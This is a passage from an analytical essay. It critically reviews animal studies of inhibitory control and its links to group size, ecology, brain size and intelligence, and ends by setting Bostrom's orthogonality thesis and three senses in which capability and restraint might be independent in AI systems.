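The next step was to see whether each kind of task goes with social or ecological variables. Dunbar and Shultz used group size and day journey length (the distance a group travels in a day) as social variables, and home range size and the percentage of fruit in the diet as ecological ones. They ran principal component analyses to see which variables go together across species:

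| Source of scores | Species | Task | Loading with group size and day journey | Loading with diet or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | 13 | Delay choice | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| MacLean and colleagues | 18 | A-not-B | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| MacLean and colleagues | 14 | Cylinder | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Amici and colleagues | 7 | A-not-B and delay choice | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Amici and colleagues | 7 | Three detour tasks | 0.19 | 0.96 |

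Species that live in larger groups and travel further each day did better at the A-not-B task and waited longer. Cylinder scores were related to the social variables, but more closely to fruit-eating. Detour scores were related to home range.

These results seem to contradict the 2014 analysis, which used some of the same data and found that group size explained almost none of the variation in primates' scores (r² near zero). The choice of method alone doesn't explain the difference, because A-not-B scores and group size load so highly on the same component (0.86 and 0.90) that their correlation must be at least 0.54, which means an r² of at least 0.29.

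Dunbar and Shultz changed several things at once. They analysed A-not-B separately from the cylinder, took group sizes from another compilation, dropped the aye-aye because its group size is uncertain and did not correct for common descent. The paper doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also leaves out dietary breadth, by far the best ecological predictor in 2014, and compares the social variables with the percentage of fruit in the diet, which had failed to predict scores in 2014 too.

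Dunbar and Shultz defend the use of component analysis by arguing that regression reverses cause and effect. The 2014 regressions used social and ecological variables to predict inhibition, whereas Dunbar and Shultz think that inhibition limits how a species can live. But an ordinary regression with one predictor gives the same r² whichever variable is the outcome, so reversing the variables can't have hidden a relationship between group size and inhibition.

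The missing phylogenetic correction is more likely to matter. Lemurs tend to live in small groups and did no better than chance on A-not-B, while monkeys and apes did well. That difference alone could produce much of a correlation between group size and A-not-B scores, even though it may reflect a single evolutionary split. Dunbar and Shultz cited earlier analyses that found no effect of phylogeny, and they got the same results when they repeated their own analyses with one average per genus. Averaging removes some repetition among close relatives, but the difference remains because there are several genera of lemurs.

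They acknowledge that they had few species. The problem is worst in the analysis of Amici and colleagues' data, which reduces six variables to three components using seven species. Those components account for 93% of the variation, but with so few species, even unrelated variables will produce a high figure.

Dunbar and Shultz also checked whether their figure for the orangutan's group size had distorted the results. When they excluded orangutans, A-not-B and waiting still loaded on the same component as group size and day journey, but home range now loaded on it too. They also analysed reversal learning, using scores from an older collection of primate experiments. Home range loaded at 0.94 on the component that included reversal learning, and group size at only 0.61. If home range is an ecological variable, as they maintain, reversal learning is at least as closely tied to ecology as to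 group size.

The grape experiment was the only one of these tests that involved another animal, yet its scores correlated with fruit-eating and home range, and hardly at all with group size. Dunbar and Shultz reply that the task isn't really social, because the rival merely receives food that the subject would have lost anyway. Their description is fair, but A-not-B and delay choice are even less social, since they involve no other animal.

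### Which causes which

To find the direction of cause, Dunbar and Shultz used mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another by way of a third. They concluded that inhibition determines group size, which in turn determines how far the group travels. In their model, *a* is the slope from A-not-B score to group size, and *b* is the slope from group size to day journey with the A-not-B score held constant. The Sobel test checks whether the product of the two differs from zero:

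z = ab / √(b²s_a² + a²s_b²)

Here s_a and s_b are the standard errors of the slopes. A z above about 2 is significant. Their model gave a z of 2.89, but z fell to 0.02 when they made day journey the middle step and group size the outcome.

The second z, 0.02, is hard to reconcile with the component analysis. Swapping group size and day journey doesn't change the statistical strength of the link between them, so z could fall that low only if A-not-B scores and day journey were almost uncorrelated. But A-not-B scores and day journey load on the same component at 0.86 and 0.90, so they must correlate at 0.53 or more. With 18 species, the second z should then be about 1.9 or higher. The large gap between the models is probably a mistake.

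Even a real gap couldn't establish which trait causes which. The correlations would look the same whether inhibition determined group size, which in turn determined travel, or group size determined both inhibition and travel. Dunbar and Shultz plausibly argue that groups need restraint to stay together, but living in large groups may also make animals more restrained.

### Are monkeys and apes unique?

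Dunbar and Shultz's broadest claim is that strategic inhibition exists only in anthropoids. It comes from Passingham and Wise's proposal that self-control depends on the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that only anthropoids have. To test this, Dunbar and Shultz compared the 2014 A-not-B scores with chance, and only the anthropoids did significantly better. On the cylinder task, the major groups of animals did not differ significantly, and carnivores may have done best.

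The A-not-B comparison included 14 anthropoid species but only six lemurs and their relatives, three birds and one rodent. With three species, an average has to be far above chance to be significant, so the comparison is weak evidence that birds lack the ability. Dunbar and Shultz point out that most of the non-primates in the sample don't live in bonded groups, and that horses, dolphins or camels might do better.

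It is also unclear why the A-not-B task should count as strategic inhibition, since the animal has no later reward to wait for. The task is much closer to motor inhibition, which Dunbar and Shultz define to include switching from one learned habit to another when the rewards change.

Delay choice fits Dunbar and Shultz's definition of strategic inhibition better, but it doesn't support the claim that only anthropoids are capable of it. In Stevens's data, black-and-white ruffed lemurs waited nearly as long as rhesus macaques and more than twice as long as tamarins. Marmosets and tamarins are anthropoids, but Dunbar and Shultz say they have no frontal pole. Crows, parrots and cuttlefish have also waited for better food. Dunbar and Shultz accept the cuttlefish result but class such waiting as a foraging skill. If it is, it is hard to see why a primate's waiting time should count as evidence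 of a social skill.

The evidence supports only the claim that monkeys and apes do better than the other animals tested so far on one A-not-B procedure. Success on that procedure may depend as much on following the experimenter's hand as on suppressing a habit.

### Hyenas and magpies in larger groups

Comparing animals of one species avoids many of these problems, since they have similar brains and bodies and largely the same diet. In *Group size and social rank predict inhibitory control in spotted hyaenas*, Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp (2019) gave the cylinder task to 60 wild hyenas from five clans in Kenya. The clans had 66 to 118 members and a strict order of rank, so low-ranking hyenas often have to hold back from food when others are present.

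Hyenas from larger clans did slightly better (P = 0.041). The effect was strongest in low-ranking animals and weakened with rank, as one would expect if hyenas learn restraint by having to give way. But the researchers tested for this pattern only after seeing an unexpected result among the males. They had predicted that adult males would do better than females, because immigrant males join a clan at the lowest rank, but they found no difference. Immigrant males also did no better than males still in their birth clan.

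Hyenas in the same clan are also not independent cases, just as related species are not in a cross-species comparison. Sixty hyenas in five clans provide only about five separate cases of clan size. The statistical model accounted for repeated trials by the same hyena but not for hyenas sharing a clan, so one clan with unusually calm or well-fed members could have a large effect on the result.

The better evidence comes from the size of the cub group in which a hyena grew up at the communal den, because that varies within clans. Groups ranged from 4 to 31 cubs, and each extra cub multiplied the odds of a correct response by 1.05. Over the full range, that multiplies the odds by 1.05^27, or about 3.7, which would raise a success rate of 60% to about 85%. The P value was 0.036, so the true effect could be much smaller. Once the model included the number of cubs, clan size no longer predicted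 success.

Other results suggest that the cylinder task measured more than restraint. The hyenas were right in 76% of trials with the clear tube, but only 85% with the opaque one, where they couldn't see the food. Many of their errors may therefore have had causes other than seeing the food. Hyenas that rushed towards the tube were less likely to succeed, and those that happened to approach parallel to it were much more likely to. A hyena could therefore look impulsive because it was hungry or because it approached from a bad angle.

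The result was similar in birds. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness* (2018), Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. In the inhibition test, a magpie passed once it had gone round to the open end of a clear cylinder three times in a row without pecking the wall. Birds from larger groups needed fewer trials to pass. They also did better at learning a colour rule, reversing it and remembering where food was.

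Group size was unrelated to young magpies' performance 100 days after they left the nest, but strongly related to it at 200 and 300 days, when the samples had shrunk to 15 and 10 birds. The timing suggests that living in a large group improves performance, rather than that clever birds form large groups. Adult magpies in the study population also stayed in the same groups for years, so the better performers had not moved to larger ones. Dunbar and Shultz's model has the opposite causal order, but both could be true, because their model concerns evolution across species and the magpie result concerns development within a lifetime.

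It is less clear that group size affects inhibition in particular. One component accounted for 65% of the variation in the magpies' performance across four tasks, and Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether it reflects cognition or motivation. A magpie that wants the cheese more may keep trying and learn every task faster. Ashton and colleagues found no link between performance and body size or foraging efficiency, and birds from larger groups did not spend longer on the tasks. These results make hunger a less likely explanation, but body size and foraging efficiency are indirect measures of how much a bird wants cheese when it is tested. The magpies also had no practice with an opaque tube, so part of their score reflects how quickly they learned what clear plastic is.

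The social effect did not extend to encounters between groups in a more recent study of magpies in the same region. In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2026), adults that met rival groups or other species more often did no better on four cognitive tasks, none of which tested inhibition.

Evidence from Japanese macaques is more specific to inhibition. In *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, Kaigaishi and Yamamoto mapped grooming among 196 free-ranging adults. Monkeys whose grooming partners were themselves well connected did better on an inhibition task but not on other cognitive tasks. Being well connected might train restraint, or restrained monkeys might make better companions.

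### Tolerant and intolerant macaques

Macaque species have similar social organisation but differ in how strictly they enforce rank. Rhesus macaques are among the least tolerant, Tonkean macaques are highly tolerant, and long-tailed macaques fall between them. Loyant, Waller and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*, gave 66 monkeys of these three species a set of touchscreen tests:

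| Measure | Rhesus | Long-tailed | Tonkean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monkeys | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| Average slowing when a distracting picture appeared (ms) | 1,279 | 235 | −293 |
| Withheld touch on no-go trials, last session (%) | 54 | 73 | 67 |
| Trials to learn the first rule | 106 | 58 | 40 |
| Trials to learn the reversed rule | 82 | 94 | 118 |

Rhesus macaques were the most distracted by pictures, including threatening faces, and the worst at withholding a touch, though in withholding a touch only their difference from long-tailed macaques was clearly significant. The results with the reversed rule did not support the hypothesis. The differences between species were not significant, and the most tolerant species needed the most trials on average. Loyant and colleagues suggest that the tolerant monkeys had learned the first rule better and so had more to unlearn.

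The pictures may also have meant different things to different species. An open-mouthed threat probably alarms a rhesus macaque more than a Tonkean macaque, so the Tonkean macaques may have needed less effort to stay calm. Experience could matter too, because the Tonkean macaques had touchscreens in their enclosures or had used them when young, while most of the rhesus macaques had never done a touchscreen task. But the long-tailed macaques were also new to such experiments and were the best at withholding a touch, so experience can't explain everything. A comparison of three species provides very little evidence about tolerance, because the species differ in many other ways.

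The macaque and hyena results support different social explanations. One is that strict hierarchies require restraint, which fits the low-ranking hyenas. The other is that tolerant societies require more restraint because each relationship is different and the right response is less predictable, which fits the macaques. A researcher who had not committed to one explanation in advance could present either result as support for the social hypothesis.

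*Heterogeneity of performances in several inhibitory control tasks* (Loyant, Waller and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of rank on any of its tests. But that comparison included only nine female rhesus macaques, too few to cast much doubt on the hyena result.

### Diet and range

Dietary breadth predicted performance less well in the grape experiment than it had in 2014. If a varied diet favours inhibition, orangutans should have done best, followed by chimpanzees, gorillas and capuchins, with bonobos and spider monkeys last. Orangutans came first, but bonobos and spider monkeys ranked above gorillas and capuchins. Fruit-eating also failed as a predictor, because the other species did not clearly outperform the leaf-eating gorillas.

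In pheasants, by contrast, the birds with poor inhibition had broader diets. The primate result could still hold, because a relationship between species can differ from one between individuals. A species may need inhibition to eat many foods that are hard to get at, while an impulsive bird may eat a wider variety because it pecks at whatever it sees. But the pheasant result casts doubt on the idea that a varied diet is a sign of restraint, because dietary breadth measures how many kinds of food an animal eats, not whether it had to pass up one food to get another.

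A better ecological measure would record how often animals leave available food for something better or abandon a familiar way of feeding. Home range is only a rough substitute, because a large range may mean that food is scattered, that the group is large, or that the animals are big and need a lot to eat.

Lemurs are a useful test because their societies are simpler than those of most monkeys. De Petrillo and colleagues tested four lemur species on several cognitive tasks and concluded that ecology explained the differences. Dunbar and Shultz object that the lemurs scored at or near chance on A-not-B and reversal learning, the two tasks they associate with social life. They add that ecology could have shaped lemurs without explaining the large brains of monkeys and apes. That is possible, but it would mean that neither explanation holds for primates in general.

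### Why the correlations keep changing

Research on brain size shows the same disagreement. Some comparisons of species find that social life predicts larger brains, and others find no link. Blackburn and colleagues report that recent phylogenetic analyses associate large brains more strongly with diet and other environmental factors. They also cite a study of 104 group-living primates that found larger brains in species whose home ranges overlapped more with those of their neighbours. This overlap might reflect social conflict between groups, but it might also depend on how food is distributed.

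One reason for the disagreement is that the predictors are closely related. When a regression includes two predictors, the slope for the first, with all variables on a common scale, is:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In Stevens's data, waiting time correlates at 0.84 with brain size and 0.75 with body mass. Brain size and body mass are very strongly correlated, so suppose r₁₂ is 0.95. An ordinary regression then gives brain size a slope of 1.31 and body mass a slope of −0.49, as though heavier animals waited less than lighter ones with the same brain size.

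Suppose slightly different measurements changed the first two correlations to 0.78 and 0.80. The slope for brain size would fall to 0.21, and the slope for body mass would rise to 0.61. With 13 species, changes this small could easily come from using another compilation of body weights or replacing one species. Slopes can shift in the same way when researchers use diet, group size and home range together to predict brain size.

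Group size depends especially heavily on how a group is defined. Stevens used logarithms and found a correlation of 0.40 between group size and waiting. Without logarithms, the same figures correlate at 0.61, which is statistically significant in an ordinary test of 13 species. Much of that correlation depends on chimpanzees and bonobos, which Stevens listed with groups of about 50. That is the size of a whole community, but its members spend much of the day in smaller parties. If we use a party size of eight for both species instead, the correlation falls to −0.07 with logarithms and −0.17 without.

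## Differences between individuals of the same species

In the 2014 experiment, species that did well on the cylinder task tended to do well on the A-not-B task too. This does not show that the two tasks measure the same ability. If they do, a monkey that beats others of its own species on one task should usually beat them on the other. Species averages can be correlated even when individual scores within each species are not.

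Suppose researchers give two tests to three animals from each of three species. Each cell below gives an animal's percentage on the first test, then on the second:

| Species | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | 40, 20 | 30, 30 |
| B | 50, 70 | 60, 60 | 70, 50 | 60, 60 |
| C | 80, 100 | 90, 90 | 100, 80 | 90, 90 |

The species averages have a correlation of 1. Within each species the correlation is −1, because the animal that does best on one test does worst on the other. Pooling all nine animals and ignoring species gives 0.8, which would hide the negative correlation within each species. Something other than inhibition could produce this pattern. For instance, species C might be the calmest around people, which would help all its members on both tests.

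Likewise, even if species with larger brains show more restraint, the more capable members of a species might show no more restraint than the others.

### The 2014 animals one by one

In *Comparative psychometrics* (2018), Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 results to compare individuals. They included every species in which more than six animals had taken both the A-not-B and cylinder tests, a total of 192 animals from 15 species. After allowing for differences between species, they found that passing the A-not-B test did not predict an animal's cylinder score (P = 0.145).

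Orangutans and olive baboons did so well on the A-not-B task that it could hardly distinguish between individuals. Without those two species, animals that passed it scored about 18% lower on the cylinder task than those that failed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 2% higher, so any relationship between the two tasks was probably negative.

The full analysis had an 81% chance of detecting a 35% advantage on the cylinder for the animals that passed. That sounds adequate, but each animal's single A-not-B trial says little about that individual. Errors of measurement weaken the correlation between two tests in a predictable way:

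observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The true r is the correlation we would see if both tests were free of error. A test's reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same animals. It equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the animals.

Suppose half the animals in a species have good inhibition and succeed on 80% of trials, while the other half succeed on 40%. If each animal has the same chance of success on both tests, the tests measure the same ability and the true r is 1. The animals' chances of success vary around 0.6 with a variance of 0.04. The result of a single trial has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so one A-not-B trial has a reliability of 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. Averaging ten cylinder trials reduces the effect of chance and raises the reliability to about 0.67. The expected correlation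 between the two tests is therefore 1 × √(0.17 × 0.67), or about 0.33.

So two tests of the same ability would correlate only weakly. If the true correlation were 0.6, we would expect to observe 0.2. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that two tests measure different abilities, unless we know how reliable the tests are.

In the example species, animals that passed the A-not-B trial would average 6.7 correct cylinder trials out of ten, and those that failed would average 5. The first group's average is a third higher, a difference far above the top of Völter and colleagues' confidence interval. The 2014 data therefore count against a single ability that varies this much between individuals, but they can't rule out one that varies less. If the two halves of the species succeeded on 70% and 50% of trials, the animals that passed would score only about 7% higher on the cylinder, and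 192 animals are too few to detect that difference reliably.

Völter and colleagues also looked at Amici and colleagues' 2008 experiment. Only the spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques had completed enough trials for individuals to be compared, and most comparisons involved only 5 to 19 animals. The chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 was at most 24%, and it would have taken a sample of 84 to raise it to 80%.

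Eight of the nine correlations between the monkeys' scores on the A-not-B, middle cup and Plexiglas-hole tasks were positive. Nine coin tosses would give eight or more heads only about 2% of the time, although these correlations aren't independent, since the same monkeys contributed to several of them. But five of the nine correlations between waiting for a larger reward and the other tasks were negative, and spider monkeys that waited longer did significantly worse on the middle cup task.

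Among individual monkeys, the A-not-B task seems to belong with the tasks that involve reaching for food. This casts some doubt on the 2025 factor analysis by Dunbar and Shultz, which used species averages from the same experiment to group the A-not-B task with waiting.

### Dogs, wolves, pheasants and macaques

In *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave 67 pet dogs up to five tests. Three were reversal learning, the middle cup task and a choice between poor food now and better food later. In the fourth, the dog had to find the open side of a clear box with sausage inside. In the fifth, the dog first learned to open an opaque box by pressing a buzzer beside it. The researchers then replaced the box with a clear one and put the buzzer behind the dog, which had to turn away from food it could see to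 press it.

A dog's result on one test did not predict its result on another. Brucks and colleagues did find three components that varied consistently between dogs, which they called persistency, compulsivity and decision speed. A dog that keeps pawing at a clear box may therefore score badly because it is slow to give up on anything, which is not quite the same as being impulsive. But only 35 of the dogs finished all five tests, and only 37 had a result for waiting, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation involving the waiting test.

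Three smaller dog studies they cite, each using a different set of tasks, also found no correlation. One gave 30 dogs the A-not-B task and a task much like the cylinder task, the two kinds of test used in the 2014 experiment.

Wolves gave similar results. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and Range (2018), in *Dogs and wolves do not differ in their inhibitory control abilities*, repeated four of the tests with 17 dogs and 12 wolves raised at the same centre in Austria. The six correlations between tests averaged 0.06 in the dogs and 0.13 in the wolves. The paper's text gives them all as below 0.37, but its table lists one of 0.42, between the wolves' errors on the clear box and their reversal learning. None of the correlations was significant, but with 12 animals a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant, so the wolf sample was too small to reliably detect a moderate one.

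The middle cup task was also far too hard for these animals. On average, they found both pieces of food in fewer than one trial in ten when the food was under the two outer cups, compared with more than half when it was under neighbouring cups. When almost every animal fails, the scores vary too little to show a correlation with any other measure.

Brucks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that shows why this matters for comparisons between species. Dogs beat wolves on the cylinder test, but wolves beat dogs at walking round a V-shaped fence to reach food. Both tests are supposed to measure the ability to stop a movement. A researcher who used only one would have concluded that domestication had improved this ability or damaged it, depending on the test.

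The pheasant results are harder to explain by small sample size. In a study of 81 birds that Völter and colleagues cite, scores on two similar-looking detour tasks with transparent barriers were unrelated, and the sample was almost large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. But experience with transparent materials improves scores in pheasants, as it does in great tits. Birds that were still learning about the barriers would have had unstable scores, which could have hidden a correlation.

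Rhesus macaques' scores on different tests of inhibition partly agree. According to the review by Loyant and colleagues, monkeys that were good at ignoring a distracting picture also tended to be good at withholding a touch on a go/no-go task, but neither score correlated with reversal learning. In their own experiments with 21 rhesus macaques, Loyant and colleagues reasoned that if all three tests depended on one ability, anything that affected that ability should affect all three scores. Males were more easily distracted than females, and middle-aged monkeys were worse than younger ones at reversing a rule, but neither age nor sex affected every test. With 21 monkeys, an effect could be significant on one test and missed on another by chance. Age may also affect how quickly a monkey learns, and so its reversal score.

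### Larger samples and the evidence from people

The best evidence for a common ability in dogs comes from a much larger sample. Loyant and colleagues report that MacLean and colleagues gave a wide range of cognitive tests to 552 dogs and found that scores on the cylinder and two detour tasks shared a common factor. A sample that size will usually detect a correlation as low as 0.12, which studies of 30 or 67 dogs would nearly always miss. The result is therefore compatible with the smaller studies' null results if scores on the tests are only weakly correlated. The common factor may not be inhibition, because in all three tasks the dog has to go round something to reach food, and a dog that is good at finding its way would do well on all of them.

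Small samples are a general problem. The studies that Loyant and colleagues reviewed had a median sample of 12 animals. The median was 7 for great apes, and also 7 for crows and parrots combined. With 12 animals, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. A typical study can therefore detect only very strong relationships between tests, and it probably overestimates the strength of any significant relationship it finds.

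The largest samples come from people. Duckworth and Kern combined 282 samples, totalling more than 33,000 adults, in a meta-analysis that Völter and colleagues summarise. Laboratory tests of executive function (the mental abilities, including inhibition, that keep behaviour directed at a goal) correlated with one another at an average of 0.15. Tests of waiting for a reward correlated with one another at 0.21. The average correlation between the two kinds of test was 0.11 and was not significant.

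Poor reliability could explain correlations this low only if the tests were very unreliable. Loyant and colleagues cite human studies that found good repeatability for several common tests. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 would mean a true correlation of 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.21. In people, then, the tests seem to measure mostly different things, with a small overlap.

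That common part may not be inhibition. In one influential model of human executive function, described by Völter and colleagues, people who do well on inhibition tests also do well on tests of updating memory and switching between tasks. Updating and switching each have some shared variation of their own, but inhibition has none beyond what all the tests share. If the model is right, a good score on a battery of inhibition tests largely reflects general executive ability. A correlation between restraint and general capability would then be unsurprising, because the two measures would partly overlap.

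Researchers need several tests of each ability in the same battery to separate these possibilities. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes a battery of nine tasks, three each for memory, switching and inhibition. The researchers first piloted the tasks to check that they were neither too easy nor too hard and that subjects made the kinds of mistakes the tasks were meant to provoke.

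### How repeatable the scores are

Whether researchers can use the attenuation formula to defend the idea of a single ability in animals depends on how reliable the animals' scores are, which few have checked. The results that Loyant and colleagues collected are mixed. Rhesus macaques performed consistently on three touchscreen tests given two weeks apart. Ashton and colleagues found that Australian magpies kept much the same relative performance on the cylinder and on reversal learning between the juvenile stage and adulthood. But North Island robins, a New Zealand songbird, did not perform consistently on the cylinder over a year.

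A robin that has solved the cylinder task once may remember how, so a repeat test doesn't measure quite the same thing as the first. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the colours or shapes used in the test, which is easier on a touchscreen than with a plastic tube. Loyant and colleagues also suggest recording a continuous measure such as waiting time, because scoring each trial as a success or failure loses information.

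A test is useless for comparing individuals if they all get nearly the same score, even if the test is reliable. Near-perfect scores, like those of great apes on the cylinder task, also can't show that the animals had an impulse to overcome, because the evidence for an impulse is that animals sometimes give in to it. Völter and colleagues recommend using tasks in which researchers can adjust the strength of the temptation. In a go/no-go task, for example, making the "go" signal more frequent should produce more errors.

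They also point out that tests with the most dependable average results often distinguish poorly between individuals, because individuals differ so little on them. The cylinder task became popular partly because it shows clear differences between species, but that is no reason to expect it to distinguish individuals within a species.

### Intelligence and waiting in chimpanzees

If the various tests have so little in common, researchers have to ask separately for each kind of restraint whether more capable individuals show more of it. They have studied this most directly for waiting. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a waiting task and a set of cognitive tests, which included judging quantities and following another individual's gaze. None of the cognitive tests directly measured inhibition. The researchers used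 them to calculate a general intelligence score, or g, for each chimpanzee.

In the waiting task, the chimpanzee first chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If it chose the larger one, it then had to keep waiting until it received the reward. This separates the decision to wait from success in waiting.

Chimpanzees with higher general intelligence (g) were better at continuing to wait once they had chosen to, but g was less closely related to how often they chose to wait. This pattern appeared in all three phases of testing, although the phases involved the same animals and so were not independent confirmations.

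The difference between deciding to wait and carrying out that decision matters because choosing not to wait isn't necessarily a failure, as the people who turned down extra M&M's showed, whereas a chimpanzee that decides to wait and then gives in has failed by its own standard. Beran and Hopkins's result suggests that capability helps an animal carry out a decision to hold back more than it influences whether the animal makes that decision.

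Their explanation is that inhibition contributes to intelligent behaviour, since an animal has to suppress its first response in order to think. That is plausible, but something else might improve both scores. A chimpanzee that is relaxed with people and pays attention to them will find it easier to sit still and to follow an experimenter's gaze. It is also not entirely clear what g means in chimpanzees. Two research groups gave versions of the same tests to about 100 chimpanzees each, and Völter and colleagues note that the scores clustered differently in the two samples. One of the groups did find a common factor, and the chimpanzees' scores on it were partly heritable.

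A later study makes it less likely that the connection was limited to those 40 animals, though some of them may have taken part in both studies. Hopkins, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with better task-based delay of gratification skills*, gave the waiting task to 88 chimpanzees and compared the results with personality ratings. Chimpanzees that were better at waiting were rated more intelligent and less impulsive. Ratings are weaker evidence than test scores, because a person who watches a chimpanzee wait calmly may take its calmness as a sign of intelligence. Older males were better at waiting than younger males, but older females were worse at it than younger females, which a simple connection between experience and patience wouldn't predict.

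Other evidence suggests that apes that do well on one nonsocial task tend to do well on others. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* reports on 48 apes of four species that took six tasks repeatedly over a year and a half. Differences between individuals were stable, and scores on the nonsocial tasks, which covered areas such as quantity, inference and executive function, showed substantial positive correlations. The social tasks correlated neither with these nor with one another. An ape's restraint around food may therefore be a poor predictor of how it behaves toward other apes, although the social tasks measured social understanding and not restraint.

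Beran and Hopkins consider the link between general intelligence and the ability to delay gratification well established in people. Part of this link may come from how researchers measure patience. When they ask people to choose between sums of money at different dates, as Rosati and colleagues did, someone who is good with numbers may see more readily that the larger sum is worth the wait. Intelligent people would then look patient without being any better at resisting temptation. Tasks in which a person has to sit through the delay avoid this problem.

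Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, add cuttlefish to the species in which self-control correlates with intelligence. However, only six cuttlefish took the waiting test, and a correlation across six animals has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the results can only suggest such a relationship.

### Dog breeds

Dog breeds fall somewhere between individuals and species. They all belong to one species, but people have bred them into very different sizes, and larger breeds have larger brains. Loyant and colleagues cite Horschler and colleagues' study of about 7,000 dogs among the studies that associate better inhibition with brain size.

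The number of dogs makes each breed's average precise, but it doesn't show whether the cleverer dogs within a breed are more restrained. As in the three-species example, a trend could exist across breeds but not within them. Breeds with big brains also have big bodies, so the two are hard to separate when comparing breeds, as they were in the 2014 experiment.

These dogs took the forbidden-food test, in which a person set the limit and the dog gained nothing obvious by respecting it. A dog's behaviour on this test may depend as much on its training and its relationship with its owner as on any general ability to stop itself. If larger-brained breeds do better, they may be better at inhibition, quicker to learn what people want, or more inclined to go along with it.

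### Breeding guppies for larger brains

All the evidence so far in this section is correlational. To test whether changes in the brain cause changes in restraint, researchers have to alter the brain. A group in Stockholm has done this by breeding guppies.

*Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* describes how researchers bred guppies with larger and smaller telencephalons. They started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. Once the pairs had bred, the researchers killed them and measured their brains. From each stock, they founded one line with the offspring of the fish in the top 20% for telencephalon size relative to the rest of the brain, and another with the offspring of those in the bottom 20%. After five generations of selection, telencephalon volume differed by about 10% between the two kinds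 of line.

Because the researchers chose the parents by their brains, not their behaviour, a consistent difference in behaviour between the lines must have come from the selection. The telencephalon itself might not be the cause, since genes that enlarge it could also affect hormones or growth. Lines can also drift apart by chance, which is why the group bred three pairs. This gives them three independent comparisons, however many fish they test. If selection had no effect, the large-telencephalon line would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight.

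The results on restraint are mixed. *Artificial mosaic brain evolution of relative telencephalon size improves cognitive performance* reports that males from the large-telencephalon lines did better on a detour task. In *Experimental mosaic brain evolution improves main executive function abilities in the guppy*, Triki, Fong and colleagues tested inhibition and other executive functions. Fish with larger and smaller telencephalons performed similarly overall on a detour task with food behind a clear barrier, but those with larger telencephalons improved more over time. When the fish had to remember which barrier hid the food, the large-telencephalon fish succeeded in 60% of 16 trials and the others in 49%.

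As with the parrots, improvement over repeated trials looks more like learning than inhibition. The memory result suggests that a larger telencephalon helps with several kinds of task, so it might raise detour scores without specifically improving restraint.

Selecting for a larger brain overall has been less successful at changing a related ability. An earlier set of lines was bred for brain size relative to body length. After five generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 15% bigger than those of the small-brained fish, with about 12% more neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, in which the rewarded option switched repeatedly. An animal can do well at this by unlearning each old rule faster, or by working out that one failure means the rule has changed. Brain size did not predict which strategy the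 fish used.

Together, the two sets of lines give some support to Dunbar's objection that total brain size is too crude a measure, because enlarging one relevant region seems to have had a larger effect than enlarging the whole brain. The comparison is rough, since the lines took different tests and the differences in brain size were small compared with those between species.

*Executive functions and brain morphology* reports the opposite of the guppy result in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a small African cichlid. Fish with smaller telencephalons did better on a detour task, as did fish with a larger optic tectum, a region that processes vision. A fish that sees well may notice a clear barrier sooner and so have less need to hold itself back. Nobody controlled which cichlids had which kind of brain, so the correlation may mislead, and telencephalon size may have had nothing to do with their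 success. The guppy researchers could test whether vision explains their own result by giving both kinds of line an opaque barrier as well as a clear one. If a larger telencephalon helps a fish resist the sight of food, its advantage should be greater when the barrier is clear.

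## Whether the animal evidence bears on AI

Breeding experiments on guppies can show whether a change in the brain causes a change in behaviour, while a comparison of 36 species can only show which traits tend to occur together. Neither can establish which combinations of traits are possible, which is the subject of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Someone who claims that capability and restraint are independent in AI systems could mean that changing one doesn't change the other, that the two aren't correlated, or that any combination of them is possible.

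### Three senses of independence

Restraint and capability are independent in the logical sense if a highly capable system could have no restraint and a weak one could have a great deal. This sense is closest to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued that an agent could use this skill for any goal, even counting grains of sand. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also said that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system any particular goal would be easy. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent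 agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

Capability and restraint are statistically independent if they don't correlate among existing systems, so that knowing which of two models is more capable doesn't help predict which is more restrained. They are causally independent if making a system more capable does not in itself make it more restrained.

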